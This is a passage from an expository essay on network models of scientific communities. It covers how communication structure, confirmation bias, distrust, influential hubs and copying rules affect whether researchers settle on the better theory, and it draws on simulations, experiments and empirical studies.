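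None of this is lock-in, because Assaad's researchers receive a new test result in every round whatever they believe and can't cut off the evidence by giving up on a theory. The simulation therefore can't test Zollman's explanation, but it does show that researchers could benefit from sharing fewer opinions and still be harmed by sharing less data. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) draws a similar distinction for researchers who consider several theories at once: telling colleagues which theory one favours spreads a change of theory, while sharing predictions made within each theory mostly improves predictions.

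### What idealized models can recommend

If the result depends on the model's assumptions, it supports only the claim that heavy communication *can* harm science, which Frey and Šešelja argue is worth little by itself. They borrow Paul Pfleiderer's caricature of a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, job loss and drunk driving, and implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. The model describes a possibility, but nobody learns anything about alcohol from it.

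They want modellers to run two kinds of test, one that varies the numbers in the model and one that replaces its unrealistic assumptions. If the result disappears when modellers make an assumption more realistic for some kind of research, the model gives no information about that kind of research. By this standard, Zollman's model does poorly, since Frey and Šešelja found no effect even in some typical cases of difficult inquiry.

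Zollman and Conor Mayo-Wilson have defended a lower standard. As Šešelja describes their view, a model meant only to show that something can happen may need no such tests, and plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases can justify it. This is reasonable for Zollman's counterexample, which, however artificial, challenges the belief that more communication always helps researchers who follow the evidence. But a counterexample is not enough to justify telling a research community to share less. The peptic ulcer case, which was supposed to connect this model to real science, also has serious problems.

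Advice needs more support, so Assaad asks modellers who want to give it either to explain why the way they model communication fits the community in question or to show that their result holds when communication is modelled differently. Šešelja does the first, listing the conditions under which heavy communication could make a community abandon the better of two theories. The inquiry has to be difficult, nothing else may be keeping researchers working on rival theories, and researchers must learn nothing about one theory by working on the other. She allows that there may be further conditions.

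Zollman has moved toward this view. His 2025 survey emphasizes diversity and treats a sparser network as one of several ways to maintain it. He writes that groups do better on difficult problems when their members try different options, but that diversity has little benefit on easy problems because people can usually find the answer alone. A sparser network also delays agreement, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem.

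## Other ways to keep rival theories alive, and the harm of keeping them too long

A community that shares every result can still keep pursuing rival theories if its members respond to those results differently. Modellers have simulated researchers who are stubborn, adventurous, biased or suspicious of each other, and found that each trait can help a community reach the better theory. In *Wisdom of the Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) compared how common strategies for bandit problems perform when used alone and when used in a network. They concluded that a strategy's performance in one setting is essentially unrelated to its performance in the other, so a habit that is bad for a lone researcher may be good for a community.

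### Strong starting beliefs

In the version of Zollman's model where both arms are uncertain, a researcher who starts with larger tallies of successes and failures is harder to persuade. Someone who starts with four successes and four failures expects an arm to succeed half the time, and so does someone who starts with fifty of each. If both then see eight successes in twelve trials, the first raises her estimate to 60% and the second to only about 52%.

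In communities of seven researchers, Zollman strengthened the starting beliefs by raising the largest possible tally from 4 to several thousand. The networks kept their usual order, with the cycle first and the complete network last, up to a maximum of about 1,000, the number of trials each researcher ran per round. At around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme of belief strength. With much stronger beliefs, the complete network was by far the best.

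Stubbornness helps the complete network because one bad round no longer persuades everyone to quit. It hurts the cycle because evidence reaches people too slowly to correct those who start out wrong. Suppose a researcher starts with 5,600 successes and 1,400 failures for the worse arm, so she expects it to succeed 80% of the time, but its real rate is 49.9%. She has to see about 2.1 million trials before her estimate falls below 50%, the real rate of the better arm. That would take her 2,100 rounds alone, or 300 rounds if all seven members used that arm and shared their results. If she also underrates the better arm, she will need a long run of good results from colleagues who use it.

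Frey and Šešelja are right that these communities would eventually find the better arm, but Zollman stopped his simulations after 10,000 rounds, when each researcher had already run ten million trials. Zollman seems right to conclude that sparse links and strong beliefs can each preserve diversity, but that together they preserve too much of it.

Karl Popper similarly suggested in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". The philosopher Miriam Solomon has argued that such stubbornness helped keep the theory of continental drift alive. But how much stubbornness is useful depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how widely people share it, and a community can hardly adjust its members' stubbornness to match.

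### Testing the option that looks worse

Researchers can also test a theory they doubt. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, they do this at a fixed rate. Modellers usually write this exploration rate as ε, which is unrelated to the ε that stood for the gap between the arms in the Bala–Goyal model.

Exploration ends a lock-in sooner when its rate is higher. If eight researchers all prefer the same option, at least one of them tests the other in about 34% of rounds when the exploration rate is 5%, and in about 97% of rounds when it is 35%. This helps explain why Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network did better at the higher rate.

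With a fixed exploration rate, people keep using the worse option even after they know which one is better. If two drugs cure 60% and 50% of patients, an exploration rate of 35% loses 3.5 cures per hundred patients indefinitely, and a rate of 5% loses half a cure. A rate that falls over time avoids most of this loss. A researcher who explores with probability 1/t in round t will explore about ten times on average in her first 10,000 rounds and will never stop entirely. If she used 1/t² instead, she would explore fewer than two times on average over an unlimited career, so lock-in would again be possible.

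A harder problem is that a researcher who tries something new bears the whole cost, while everyone who sees her results benefits. Suppose a trial costs her c and produces information worth v to each of N people, including her. The trial is worthwhile for the group if N × v is greater than c, but for her only if v is greater than c. With c = 1, v = 0.3 and N = 6, the group gains 1.8 at a cost of 1, while she loses 0.7. She would do better to wait for a colleague to run the trial, and so would each of her colleagues, which economists call free riding. Sharing results more widely makes each experiment more valuable to the group, but it also gives each researcher more colleagues to wait for.

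Kummerfeld and Zollman therefore challenge the idea that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. They argue that encouraging unpopular and risky work would improve the results in some situations.

There is some evidence that people free ride in this way. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave subjects a bandit problem in which information was a public good, and the subjects' choices were consistent with strategic free riding. Their choices were also messier than the theory predicted. Subjects often switched between options, and some became "lonely pioneers".

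Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found that simulated researchers can free ride when they copy each other's methods. Communities whose members copied a randomly chosen colleague with a better method than their own usually ended up with better methods than communities whose members always copied the best one they could see, because they tried more approaches along the way. In a mixed community, everyone eventually used the same method, but those who copied the best did better early on and still benefited from the others' wider search.

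Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, prove that patient people, who care about what the group learns later, can solve the problem themselves but won't necessarily do so. In their model, each person gets one private clue about which option is better, then chooses repeatedly while watching what others choose. If there are enough people and they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone) in which almost everyone does nearly as well as if they knew the answer. A few people accept a short-term loss to act on their clues, because this may lead others to reveal theirs. But there is also an equilibrium in which people do little better than they would alone. The result applies only loosely to research, because people in the model reveal clues they already have and don't run new experiments.

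In medicine, the principle of equipoise sets a further limit. Doctors should enrol patients in a trial only when they are uncertain which treatment is better, so they should not deliberately give patients a treatment they believe is worse. Disagreement among doctors can help. If half of them favour each drug, the profession can collect evidence about both without asking anyone to prescribe against their own judgement.

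### Ignoring unwelcome results

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) report that some confirmation bias might help a group learn, but too much produces long-term polarization, in which subgroups settle permanently on different theories.

In the original model, a researcher who sees a colleague's result calculates how probable it was given her own beliefs. She accepts the result with probability λ^t, where λ is the probability she calculated and t measures her bias. If t is 0, she is unbiased and accepts every result. If she considered a result 5% likely, her chance of accepting it is 22% when t is 0.5, 5% when t is 1, and 0.25% when t is 2. Researchers always accept their own results, whatever their bias.

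Gabriel and O'Connor ran this model 1,000 times for each setting, with the same tiny gap between the arms that Zollman used. In several kinds of network, more biased communities settled on the better arm more often. The same happened in a second version, where researchers considered only which theory a result favoured. The bias made little difference on easy problems, and it always delayed agreement, sometimes greatly.

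The bias in the first version is stronger than the word "moderate" suggests. When a batch contains 1,000 trials of an arm that succeeds about half the time, even the most likely number of successes has a probability of only about 2.5%. With t at 1, a researcher therefore ignores at least 97% of her colleagues' batches, including most of those that agree with her. With t at 0.5, she ignores at least 84%. Much of the benefit probably comes from her seeing less evidence of any kind, as she would in a sparse network.

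However strong this bias is, researchers still have some chance of accepting each result, so the community always agrees eventually. Gabriel and O'Connor then modeled researchers who discard every result they consider less likely than a fixed threshold. These communities could split permanently, with each side finding the other's results too improbable to consider. Under the highest thresholds, almost every community split, and fewer researchers ended up with the right belief. A low threshold made little difference and sometimes helped slightly.

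In a talk at the London School of Economics, Zollman described another model in which biased scientists did better than unbiased ones. He warned that such communities are very fragile, because small changes in their social structure can take them "from being excellent to being abysmal". The structure of real communities changes all the time as people move jobs and start collaborations, so it would be reckless to rely on bias.

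### Distrust between groups

Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel simulated communities of two groups that distrust each other, and found that moderate distrust can improve learning. The earlier example of four medical researchers shows how this could work. Dora, the most hopeful of the four, quit the better treatment when her own disappointing result and Clara's lowered her belief in it to 0.4632. If she had counted Clara's result at half strength, multiplying her odds by the square root of two thirds instead of two thirds, her belief would have been about 0.51. She would have kept testing the better treatment while still learning something from Clara.

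Fazelpour and Steel also simulated people who conform to members of their own group, and found that mixed communities learned better than uniform ones when the pressure to conform was mild. According to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on idealized models, distrust can help because it slows the spread of information, which can stop people from converging on a false belief, and mixed communities do better because the mere presence of people from other groups reduces the pressure to conform. The finding about conformity is a reason to have more varied communities, but neither finding justifies encouraging distrust.

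O'Connor and Weatherall simulated researchers who distrust anyone whose beliefs differ from their own. A little distrust did no harm. When the distrust was stronger, researchers began to ignore people on the other side entirely, and the community polarized.

### When sharing goes only one way

Distrust can also be one-sided. In the dissertation chapter "Epistemic Advantage on the Margin", Wu (2023) considered a dominant group that ignores or discounts the evidence of a marginalized group, while the marginalized group listens to everyone. The marginalized group reached the truth more often than it would have in a community where everyone listened. It saw all the evidence, and that evidence was more varied because the dominant group learned from fewer results and so took longer to give up on unpromising theories. When the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's evidence heavily enough,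 it could remain wrong permanently while the marginalized group was right.

Wu found the same pattern when a small group refuses to share, as companies often do while still reading published research. The group's secrecy helped preserve variety in everyone else's work, and the group benefited from that variety. The scientists who shared could be left with the worse theory.

A community's average accuracy may therefore not show who benefits. In both models, the group that saw everything gained because other people were missing evidence. But being right may be of little use to the marginalized researchers if the dominant group, which would not listen to them, makes the decisions.

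### Holding both theories at once

In the models so far, diversity comes from different people favouring different theories. Hallgren and colleagues simulated agents who each keep two rival theories in mind, with a set of predictions for each and a separate weight for how much they favour it. They compared these "pluralists" with "monists", who have only one set of estimates.

Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. The phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance, so the burnt material should lose mass, while the oxygen theory held that burning absorbs something from the air, so the material should gain mass. Agents receive noisy measurements of how far something has burned, how much gas it has taken up and how its mass has changed. After each measurement, a pluralist first gives more weight to the theory that predicted it better, and then revises the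 theories' predictions. A theory therefore loses support for a failed prediction even if she can adjust it to fit afterwards.

In the first simulation, 16 agents shared everything. For 80 rounds the measurements showed a loss of mass, and the agents came to favour phlogiston. Then the measurements began to show a gain. The agents did not switch immediately, because the new measurements had to outweigh the support phlogiston had already built up. They became uncertain, and then confident in oxygen. A monist could only have revised her estimates, with no sign that her explanation had changed.

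The second simulation distinguished between sharing what each theory predicts and sharing how much agents favour each theory. Eight agents measured only gas uptake and eight measured only mass, which increased throughout. When the two groups shared only predictions, the mass observers favoured oxygen and the gas observers favoured phlogiston. Both theories predict the same average gas uptake, so the gas observers had almost no useful evidence, and they probably favoured phlogiston because its prediction was slightly narrower. When the groups also shared how much they favoured each theory, everyone came to favour oxygen.

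In the third simulation, the measurements again changed after 80 rounds, but only four of the 24 agents still received them in full. The other twenty gave the gas and mass measurements a hundredth of the usual weight. These twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared their support for the theories, but without that sharing they had still not reached that level of certainty after 600 rounds. When agents shared only their predictions, the twenty predicted slightly better but moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication. This is probably because agents who pool their predictions help each other adjust the phlogiston theory to the new measurements, which then count less against it.

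Sharing support worked well here because the best-informed agents were right. If they had been misled, the same messages would presumably have spread their mistake. The simulations also can't show whether pluralism prevents lock-in, because the agents don't choose experiments and neither theory ever disappears. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting agents choose their experiments in future work. A real theory needs people to develop it, so having everyone keep it in mind may not be enough.

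### When disagreement lasts too long

Most of these mechanisms delay agreement, including in communities that would have found the better theory anyway. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways to avoid settling too early: fewer links, larger communities, stronger starting beliefs, different learning methods and weak ties. They found that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources.

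In the models of confirmation bias, distrust and one-way listening, delay turns into lasting polarization only once people start to disregard some of the evidence completely. This is because a researcher in the Bala–Goyal model who discounts a colleague's results, but doesn't ignore them, will still be persuaded by a large enough surplus of successes, provided that the colleague keeps testing. If she ignores the results, she won't be persuaded however many successes the colleague reports.

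Discounting other researchers' results very heavily can be almost as bad in practice. Ann, the most sceptical of the four medical researchers, needed about two months of results from an outside hospital to change her mind. If she gave those results 1% of their proper weight, she would need more than fifteen years, and patients would receive the worse treatment during that time. Outsiders can also exploit a disagreement that goes on for too long, as the tobacco industry did when it funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease.

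| Mechanism | Why rival theories last longer | Who gains or pays | When it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong starting beliefs | One bad round changes few minds | Everyone waits longer for agreement | Links are also sparse |
| Deliberate exploration | Someone keeps testing the unpopular option | The explorer pays, and everyone who sees her results gains | Exploration stays high after the answer is clear |
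| Mild confirmation bias | Researchers skip many of their colleagues' results | The community gains accuracy and loses time | Researchers reject every unwelcome result |
| Distrust between groups | Each group discounts the other's results | Both groups can gain if distrust is moderate | The groups stop listening to each other |
| One-way sharing | The group with less evidence takes longer to drop theories | The group that sees everything gains | The other group stays wrong |
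| Holding both theories | Each agent keeps a weight on both | Poorly informed agents gain if well-informed ones share their support | Untested, since neither theory can disappear |

Deliberate exploration looks like the best of these methods for a community that can organize it. It produces new evidence about the neglected theory and lets everyone see all the results, whereas bias and distrust work by making people use less of the evidence they have. The community can also reduce exploration once the answer is clear, but it can't easily reduce its members' stubbornness or suspicion. Researchers left to themselves will explore too little, though, so somebody has to pay them to work on theories that look worse, for example through grants reserved for unpopular research.

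## What central and influential scientists do to a community's conclusions

Most of the researchers in the models so far are equals, but real communities have famous professors, rich laboratories and committees that approve grants. People who complain that a field is too centralized may mean that everyone hears from everyone, that a few people have most of the links, or that a few people decide what the others work on. A field can have one of these features without the others. A complete network has every possible link and no hub. In a *star*, one member is linked to everybody and the others are linked only to her, so a star of ten has just nine of the 45 possible links, and the hub is part of all nine. A grant committee can end a line of research without sharing any results with the people doing it. In the traditional ulcer story, Palmer had a huge audience but no power to stop anyone from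 looking for bacteria.

### The royal family

The best-known warning about hubs concerns the "royal family", a small group whom everyone observes. Bala and Goyal imagined infinitely many people in a line, each of whom sees her own results and those of her two neighbours. The new method, B, is better, and everyone starts out mildly favouring it and tries it once per round. Without a royal family, this community is certain to settle on B, because an infinite line always includes people whose results are good enough to keep them using it.

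Suppose that everyone also sees the results of the same five people, and that B succeeds 60% of the time. The chance that all five fail on their first try is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they do, each person in the line sees five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. Seeing two more failures than successes multiplies her odds that B is better by (2/3)², or 4/9. Bala and Goyal assumed that everyone starts with odds below 9 to 4, a belief of about 0.69, so everyone's belief falls below one half and the whole community abandons B at once. Infinitely many people tried B in that round and about 60% of them succeeded, but nobody saw more than eight of the results.

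The 1% risk doesn't shrink as the community grows, and greater optimism doesn't remove it. If everyone started out 99% sure of B, a long enough run of failures in the royal family could still lead them all to abandon it. Bala and Goyal found that the community is safe if, for any degree of confidence short of certainty, someone starts out more confident than that. It can also be safe if a single trial can produce evidence of unlimited strength, because someone will then get a result strong enough to outweigh whatever the royal family has reported. Simple successes and failures can't provide such strong evidence, since one success in the example only multiplies the odds by 1.5.

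Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a royal family can prevent learning even when agents are strategic, meaning that they plan ahead and draw conclusions from other people's choices. This can happen if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. Their guarantee of learning requires that nobody observes too many people, and that whenever one person observes another, a short chain of observation leads back the other way. Royal families break the second condition because no short chain leads from them back to most of the people who observe them.

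Adding a royal family to a line both adds links and distributes them unequally, so the theorem can't show which change causes the harm. Zollman attributed the harm to the extra links, because density predicted failure in his small networks and inequality did not.

His result doesn't show that royal families are harmless, though. The links in his networks are mutual, so the hub of a wheel hears from everyone she influences, and in a group of six even the best-connected person has only five neighbours. His researchers also share raw results. A hub's batch of trials reaches more people than anyone else's, but each recipient counts it once and gives it the same weight as any other batch.

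### When people average their opinions

Hubs matter more when people share conclusions. In the opinion-averaging model, everyone starts with an estimate and no new evidence arrives. In each round, each person replaces her estimate with the average of her own and her neighbours' estimates. Everyone in a connected network ends up with the same opinion. But as Zollman explains in his 2025 survey, people count the same opinions repeatedly in the process, especially those of well-connected people.

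The final opinion is easy to calculate. Multiply each person's current opinion by the number of people in her average, including herself, and add up the results. This total never changes. Each person's new opinion, multiplied by the number of people in her average, is the sum of the old opinions she saw, and each old opinion appears in exactly as many of these sums as its owner has neighbours, plus one for the owner herself. Each person's share of the final opinion is therefore:

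share = (her neighbours + 1) / (the same number added up over everyone)

In a star of ten, this number is 10 for the centre and 2 for each of the other nine, for a total of 28. The centre's starting opinion therefore makes up 10/28 of the final opinion, or about 36%, and each of the others makes up about 7%. In a regular network, where all ten have the same number of neighbours, each share is 10%.

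The last column of the table shows how much this reduces accuracy if everyone is equally reliable and their errors are independent. It gives the number of people whose opinions, weighted equally, would average out to an estimate as accurate as the network's final opinion.

| Network of ten | Links | Largest share | As accurate as the average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 36% | 5.8 people |
| Wheel | 18 | 22% | 8.7 people |
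| Cycle | 10 | 10% | 10 people |
| Complete network | 45 | 10% | 10 people |

The cycle and the complete network are equally accurate here, even though the complete network is much denser. The wheel has twice as many links as the star and is more accurate, because the extra links reduce the hub's share of influence. These results are nearly the reverse of what Zollman found for researchers who choose what to test. The danger of a hub therefore depends partly on whether researchers share their data or their conclusions.

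A central scientist who knows more than the others can make the group more accurate. Zollman notes that when people differ in reliability, the best networks give the most links to the most reliable people. In the ten-person star, the centre's opinion counts five times as much as anyone else's, which is ideal if her expected squared error is a fifth of theirs. The star is more accurate than a regular network only if she is considerably more reliable than the others, with an expected squared error less than three eighths of theirs, or a typical error below about 61% of theirs.

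### Testing hubs with real groups

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested these predictions on networks of 40 people. Subjects estimated quantities, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, and could revise their guesses after seeing their neighbours'. Some networks were decentralized, with the same number of neighbours for everyone, and others were centralized. A control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's. The researchers placed people in the networks at random, so the central members had no special expertise.

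The average guess became more accurate in decentralized groups, while centralized groups were more likely to become less accurate. The improvement is a little surprising, because the average in a regular network would not change if everyone gave each opinion equal weight. But people whose first guesses were good tended to revise them less, so they had more influence than equal weighting would give them.

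In centralized groups, the outcome depended on the hub. In the ten-person star, averaging moves the group's opinion two sevenths of the way from its original average towards the hub's guess. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) makes the related point that a centralized group improves only if its central member pulls the average in the right direction. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 gumballs, the group's average guess is 800 and the hub guesses 2,000. The final opinion is about 1,143, so the group's error falls from 200 to 143 even though the hub was off by 1,000. But if the average was already 1,010 and the hub guessed 900, the group would end up at about 979, and its error would grow from 10 to 21. That hub could easily have been the most accurate person in the group, because an average is often closer to the truth than any of the individual guesses.

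Adding more people does little to dilute a hub's mistakes. As a star network grows, the central member's share of the final opinion falls towards one third but never below it. The outer members' errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but the central member's error remains. Becker (2018), in a dissertation that includes the experiment, goes further and concludes that a centralized group's accuracy depends only on that of its central members.

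*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the spread of first guesses also matters. Suppose nine people guess 900 gumballs and one guesses 5,000, for an average of 1,310. If the group forms a star network with a randomly chosen hub, there is a 90% chance that the hub guessed 900, and the group's final opinion is then 1,193, which is more accurate than the average. There is a 10% chance that the hub guessed 5,000, and the final opinion is then 2,364. A centralized group can therefore do better than a decentralized one most of the time but much worse in the remaining cases.

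In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that included a royal family network, which has highly connected celebrities. Subjects each received a private clue and made a guess, then repeatedly saw their neighbours' guesses and revised their own. The royal family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than a random network or one made of loosely connected clusters, while the clustered network was more likely to leave people divided. Subjects couldn't gather new evidence, so the experiment confirms that celebrities can spread a mistaken opinion but doesn't test whether they cause lock-in.

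Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd, which means pooling estimates people already have. Its effect may be different when people still have to look for a solution. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* considers two features that researchers usually blame for the failures of centralized groups: people at the edge can't share ideas directly with each other, and the centre can quickly spread a bad judgement. It presents experimental evidence that centralization can help in problems of exploration. This is plausible because a star network, in which everyone is linked only to the centre, is very sparse, and people who don't hear each other's ideas have more chance to develop different ones.

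### The power to assign work

In these studies, a hub can mislead other researchers, but they still choose for themselves which arm to test. The calculation for lone researchers in the Bala–Goyal model suggests roughly how much worse a group could do if someone chose for them. Suppose a director sees all the results of six researchers and assigns everyone to the arm she favours. If her starting belief is random, the group misses the better arm between 50% and 69% of the time, much like a lone researcher. Six researchers who share all their results but choose for themselves miss it a little under 20% of the time.

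But a director could also use her power to keep a theory under study. She could order two of the six to go on testing the unpopular arm and share the burden among all six, which would solve the free-riding problem from the last section. The outcome depends on whether she assigns everyone by her own best guess or keeps some people on the alternative. Managers who allocate work inside a single AI lab would have the same choice.

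### What happens when a star scientist dies

An eminent scientist's effect on a real field is hard to observe, because eminent scientists may choose promising fields or make them promising. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) addressed this problem by studying deaths. They identified 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars published as senior author in the last five years of life, they used a PubMed algorithm to find articles on closely related topics, which together made up a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

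After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than they would have otherwise, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. After five years, these non-collaborators had made up for the whole decline. Most of them had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and the growth came mostly from papers that did not cite earlier work in it. Their increase was largest for the most influential papers. They published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1% of their year, but no more papers that ranked in the bottom quarter.

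Few of the stars had used formal power to exclude outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. In support of this, they found that work by outsiders rose by about 13% after a more highly cited star died, but by only about 4% after a less cited one died.

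Stars may have exerted power through their collaborators. In the subfields of highly cited stars, work by outsiders rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on a grant panel, and did not rise where more had. But the second group of subfields is small, its estimate is imprecise, and the two groups could differ in other ways.

The evidence that the deaths caused the influx is good. Before the deaths, publishing followed similar trends in both sets of subfields, and the main results hold for sudden deaths as well as expected ones. But a death removes a reputation, a laboratory, a grant holder and a channel of communication, so the study can't identify which of these had discouraged outsiders. It also doesn't show that the stars were wrong. The new papers were well cited, but they did not radically overturn earlier work, and citations measure how much researchers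 use a paper, which is an imperfect guide to whether it is right.

### Centralized fields and replication

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) came closer to measuring truth. They collected published claims that a particular drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and checked them against a large programme of automated experiments. They compared communities using 2,493 claims from 1,282 articles, with at least two published findings for each claim. Claims held up less often when they came from centralized communities, where the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods, than when more independent teams had used more varied methods.

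One likely reason is *shared error*, a mistake that biases everyone's evidence in the same direction, so pooling results does not cancel it. Ten papers that use the same faulty technique can agree and all be wrong. This differs from lock-in because the community may be collecting plenty of evidence.

Nobody assigned these researchers to centralized or decentralized communities, so the comparison can't establish what caused the difference. Centralized communities may form around harder questions. Papers that share authors also tend to share methods, and if the methods caused the difference, breaking up the collaborations would achieve little unless the new teams used different methods. A drug can also have a real effect in one tissue that an automated experiment on other cells fails to reproduce.

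### Do the most influential researchers have the best theories?

A hub does less harm if scientists become influential by being right. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tests whether they do by simulating communities in which nobody starts out as a hub, but some become hubs because others copy them.

In Louis and Dubova's simulations, each scientist runs experiments on an artificial world that has patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Her theory is a small neural network trained to predict the results. Scientists share data, and sometimes one of them replaces part of her theory with part of a colleague's. In some communities they strongly prefer to copy theories that appear successful, and in others they copy almost at random. A theory appears successful if it fits the data scientists have already collected, but Louis and Dubova, unlike the scientists, could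 also test it against the underlying world. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings and between 20 and 200 scientists.

Copying apparent success concentrated influence in a few scientists and made the theories within a community much more alike. It hardly changed the average quality of theories, but it improved the worst ones and made the best ones worse. In the bottom quarter, the typical prediction error was 114 in communities with a strong preference for success and 168 in those with none. In the top quarter, it was 88 with the preference and 68 without. Scientists with bad theories gained by copying better ones, but the community explored too little to find outstanding theories.

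A scientist's influence was an unreliable sign of her theory's quality. Louis and Dubova found that the correlation between influence and a theory's true performance weakened as they made the theories more flexible, and was indistinguishable from zero for the most flexible ones. A flexible theory can fit the noise in old data, which makes it look good to colleagues without helping it predict anything new. Even in success-biased communities where influential scientists tended to have better theories, the benefit was almost twice as large for the worst theories as for the best.

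A computer then searched for the settings that would make theories look as successful as possible. It chose the most flexible theories available and a strong preference for copying success. Compared with communities given random settings, these communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success. Influence within them was about as unequal as citations are in real fields, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 0.69, against 0.63 in genetics and 0.80 in astrophysics. That match is weak evidence about real science, because citations are unequal for many reasons, including the age of papers and the habits of each field.

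Louis and Dubova also report that scientists overrate their theories in every kind of community, and more so on complex problems. The size of the overestimate is hard to interpret because they report apparent error as an absolute amount and actual error as a percentage. This doesn't affect their comparisons of actual performance between communities. A more important limitation is that everyone in a given simulation copies in the same way, so the results can't show whether a few scientists who ignore popularity would be enough to find the better theories. In Wu's mixed communities, researchers who copied the best benefited from the wider search of those who didn't, which suggests that a minority could help.

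## Models of search among many interlocking choices

A researcher in a bandit model chooses between complete methods. Most real projects consist of many smaller choices, and the value of each depends on the others. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin 2026) gives the example of teams developing a treatment for a neglected disease, who must decide how to screen molecules, which animals to test them on, how patients will take the drug and how to run the clinical trials. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Nobody can try them all, so each team starts with one combination and adjusts it.

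Modellers often represent this kind of problem with an *NK landscape*, which comes from theoretical biology. An approach consists of N decisions, each with two options. Each decision makes a contribution between 0 and 1, which depends on the option chosen and on the choices made in K other decisions. The quality of the whole approach, called its *fitness*, is the average contribution:

fitness = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

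In simulations, a computer randomly draws 2^(K+1) contributions for each decision, one for every combination of the choices that affect it.

### A peak with no way up

Suppose a team has to make three decisions about a treatment: whether it is a pill or an injection, whether patients take it at home or get it from a nurse, and whether the doses are daily or monthly. N is 3 because there are three decisions, and K is 1 because the value of each depends on one other. The value of the drug's form depends on who gives it, the value of that choice depends on the schedule, and the value of the schedule depends on the form.

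In a simple example, a decision contributes 0.5 if it and the decision it depends on both take the first option, 0.9 if both take the second, and 0.2 if they differ.

| Approach | Contributions | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily pill at home | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| One change, such as a daily injection at home | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Two changes, such as a daily injection from a nurse | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43 |
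| Monthly injection from a nurse | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

A team that uses the daily pill and tests one change at a time will reject all three changes, because each lowers fitness to 0.30. It will never reach the monthly injection, which is almost twice as good. The daily pill is a *local peak*, an approach that no single change can improve.

The word "landscape" comes from picturing each approach as a place and its fitness as the height there. If K is 0, the team can settle each decision separately, so the landscape has one peak and any sensible search will find it. As K increases, the landscape becomes *rugged*, with many local peaks. If every decision depends on all the others, approaches that differ by one decision have unrelated fitness. An approach is then a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 decisions, that makes about 50,000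 peaks.

Copying lets a team jump to a distant part of the landscape, but the jump can be a mistake. Suppose a second team is using daily injections at a clinic, an approach with a fitness of 0.43. It could reach the best approach with one change, by switching to a monthly schedule. But if it first hears that the daily pill scores 0.50, it may copy the pill, and then both teams are stuck.

### Copying the best

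David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this problem in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). At regular intervals, each agent in their model copies the best solution among its neighbours if it is better than its own. Otherwise the agent changes one randomly chosen decision and keeps the change if it helps. Lazer and Friedman compared a complete network with a lattice, in which agents see only those closest to them. The complete network did better at first, because everyone could immediately copy the best solution found so far. But the lattice did better in the long run, because its members explored more of the landscape before they agreed.

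In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) found the same pattern with 30 scientists and ten decisions. Scientists in the complete network improved quickly but often got stuck, while those in the cycle improved slowly but usually ended with better results. Letting scientists also share approaches they had just tried and rejected made almost no difference, since colleagues with the same standards would reject them too.

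A community can avoid much of this problem if its members don't always copy the best solution they see. In Wu's simulations, which use Lazer and Friedman's model, communities that always copied the best solution became much less accurate as their networks became denser, while those that copied a random solution better than their own stayed accurate. A complete network that copied at random could outperform a very sparse one that copied the best. The treatment example suggests why. A team at 0.30 that sees colleagues at 0.50 and 0.43 will get stuck if it copies the best, but if it picks at random it has an even chance of choosing the approach that leads to 0.90.

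The agent then needs time to make the last change before it copies again. Wu found that the random rule performed best in every setting where agents searched alone for at least one round between copying, but not in every setting where they could copy each round.

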